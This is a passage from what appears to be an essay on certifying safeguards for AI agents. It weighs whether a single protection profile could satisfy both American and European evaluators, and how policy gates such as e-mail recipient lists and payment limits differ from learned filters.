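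A single profile might also not satisfy both American and European evaluators. Patel notes that their methods have diverged, and considers it an open question whether they will converge or split into regional systems. A profile with only prescribed tests would suit NIAP but not European laboratories, so a vendor selling in both markets might have to pay for two evaluations.

These objections are much stronger for learned filters than for policy gates, because nobody has settled what a requirement for a learned filter should state. A committee writing a profile for policy gates could start with a few common cases, such as e-mail recipients and payment limits. The hardest part would probably be agreeing on which other routes the customer has to close, because every customer gives its agents different tools.
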